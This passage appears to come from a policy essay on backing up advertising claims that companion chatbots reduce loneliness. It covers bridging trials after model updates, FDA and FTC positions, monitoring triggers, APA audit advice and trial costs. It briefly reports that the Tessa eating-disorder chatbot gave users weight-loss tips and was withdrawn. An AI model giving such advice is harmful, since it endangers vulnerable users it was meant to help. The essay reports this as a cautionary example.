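| Romantic role-play, long-term memory, a teenage audience or a stronger claim | New trial | The old trial tested a different product, group or claim |

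In a regression test, the company sends the same messages to the old and new versions and checks whether any replies have got worse. Whether the test catches a decline depends on how the company scores the replies. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* argues that common measures such as empathy ratings and satisfaction surveys are insensitive to the clinical qualities that determine safety. These measures may also be poor guides to loneliness, since the chatbot Sam scored highly for empathy but did no better than a journal.

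A bridging study connects the original trial's results to the new version, usually by comparing the old and new versions directly. It is normally smaller than the original trial, but that is difficult when the benefit is small. To show that the new version keeps at least half of the 1.5-point advantage, the company would have to rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points. That would take about 2,800 people per group, seven times as many as in the original trial. Adjusting for starting scores could reduce that to about 1,300 per group, if they predict final scores as well as they did in *Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978), which reported a correlation of 0.73 over two months.

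A cheaper bridging study could measure how heard people feel, or how lonely they are just after a chat. It could show that the new version still provides momentary relief, but not that it still provides the lasting benefit.

A company with a million users could run the larger comparison by giving the new version to a random group of consenting users first, then sending the loneliness questionnaire to them and to a similar group on the old version. *Risk-based test framework* recommends such limited rollouts, with careful monitoring and stopping rules set in advance. A smaller company could keep the tested version on sale, or state beside the claim that the study tested an earlier model. That statement would be honest but would give buyers little reason to expect the same result from the new version.

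Sometimes an outside supplier changes the model without the seller choosing it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how device makers should detect such updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A companion company could require notice of updates in its contract and rerun its regression tests every week in case the supplier fails to give notice. Lenz adds that performance can drift even without a distinct modification.

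The FDA is also considering letting model suppliers file confidential information with the agency for device makers to use. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The same principle makes sense for advertising, because the seller, not the supplier, makes the claim.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

After launch, the company needs to monitor its users as well as the chatbot's replies. It could send the UCLA questionnaire to a random sample of new customers when they join, and to the same people eight weeks later, even if they have stopped using the app. Their scores can't show that the app works, but if they improve by an average of 1 point, compared with 4 points for app users in the trial, the company has a reason to investigate.

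The FDA has asked for comments on what should trigger a response when an AI device's performance changes, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. A seller could set similar triggers for its claim before launch, when it has less to lose by being strict. It should withdraw or rewrite the claim if:

- a larger or better trial finds no benefit
- the tested version is no longer on sale and no study connects it to the current one
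- customers turn out to be much younger or more unwell than the participants, or use the app far less
- serious harms prove more common than the trial suggested
- complaints or a copy test show that readers expect more than the trial found

The FTC's example of the first trigger resembles the POM Wonderful case. A fruit-drink company would deceive buyers if it kept promoting a small favourable study after two larger trials found no difference. A narrower claim based on a subgroup that did well in the last trial would also be deceptive, because the company found that subgroup only by searching the data afterwards.

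Withdrawing a claim is much easier than withdrawing a product. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot Tessa after finding that it gave users weight-loss tips (Harris, 2025). Taking a companion away can distress the people who depend on it, but they lose nothing when the company deletes a sentence from its website. The company also has to remove the claim from app stores and paid influencers' posts, and check that the chatbot doesn't keep repeating it.

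### Audits and access for researchers

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) gives the most detailed professional recommendations. It recommends that independent auditors check AI products intended for wellness or mental health support for safety, efficacy, bias and data security before release, and that people regularly review a representative sample of conversations afterwards. It also recommends that developers give independent researchers access to relevant data, within the limits of privacy and the law, and make no claims "not sustained by science".

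An auditor could test a chatbot's safety in a few weeks, but would need a trial to examine in order to assess efficacy, which makes the evidence file useful. With access to the trial data, the auditor could rerun the analysis, compare it with the registered plan and confirm that the company still sells the version it tested. The company would probably pay for the audit, so the contract should let the auditor publish an unfavourable result.

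The American Psychological Association calls human review of a representative sample the only scalable way to monitor systemic risks. Such a review works well for common problems but can miss rare ones. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a dangerous reply, reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations have only about a 39% chance of seeing one. They should also read a separate sample of conversations that mention suicide or self-harm.

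The association's safety advice includes limiting a chatbot's memory so that users don't imagine a continuous relationship. That might reduce emotional dependence, but a company that removed memory after its trial would be selling a different product from the one it tested. If users are at risk, it should still make the change, then retest the product or withdraw the claim.

The association can't enforce its advisory, and no companion-AI company appears to have publicly committed to all of these measures. Sellers also can't use the advisory as proof of benefit. It mentions studies linking purpose-built wellness products to less loneliness, but the FTC does not accept a professional body's advice as a substitute for the underlying research.

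### What small companies can afford

Small companies may object that only large competitors can afford all this. At the rates Guingrich and Graziano paid participants in their Replika trial, paying 800 people over eight weeks would cost up to about $150,000, not counting staff or analysis. A small company might spend that money and then have to replace its model a few months later.

The FTC considers the cost of research, but says that high cost doesn't entitle a seller to make any claim it likes without evidence. A company that can't afford a trial can make a narrower claim, such as "someone to talk to at any hour", and support it with records showing that the app answers at any hour. The pictures and testimonials around those words must be equally modest, because the FTC judges the ad's net impression. The company would still need to pay for safety tests.

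A narrower claim may still put an honest small company at a disadvantage if its rivals advertise "reduces loneliness" without evidence and nobody stops them. That is a good argument for more enforcement, but not for letting everyone make the claim. Several small companies could also split the cost of a single university-run trial with a shared control group and a separate group for each app.
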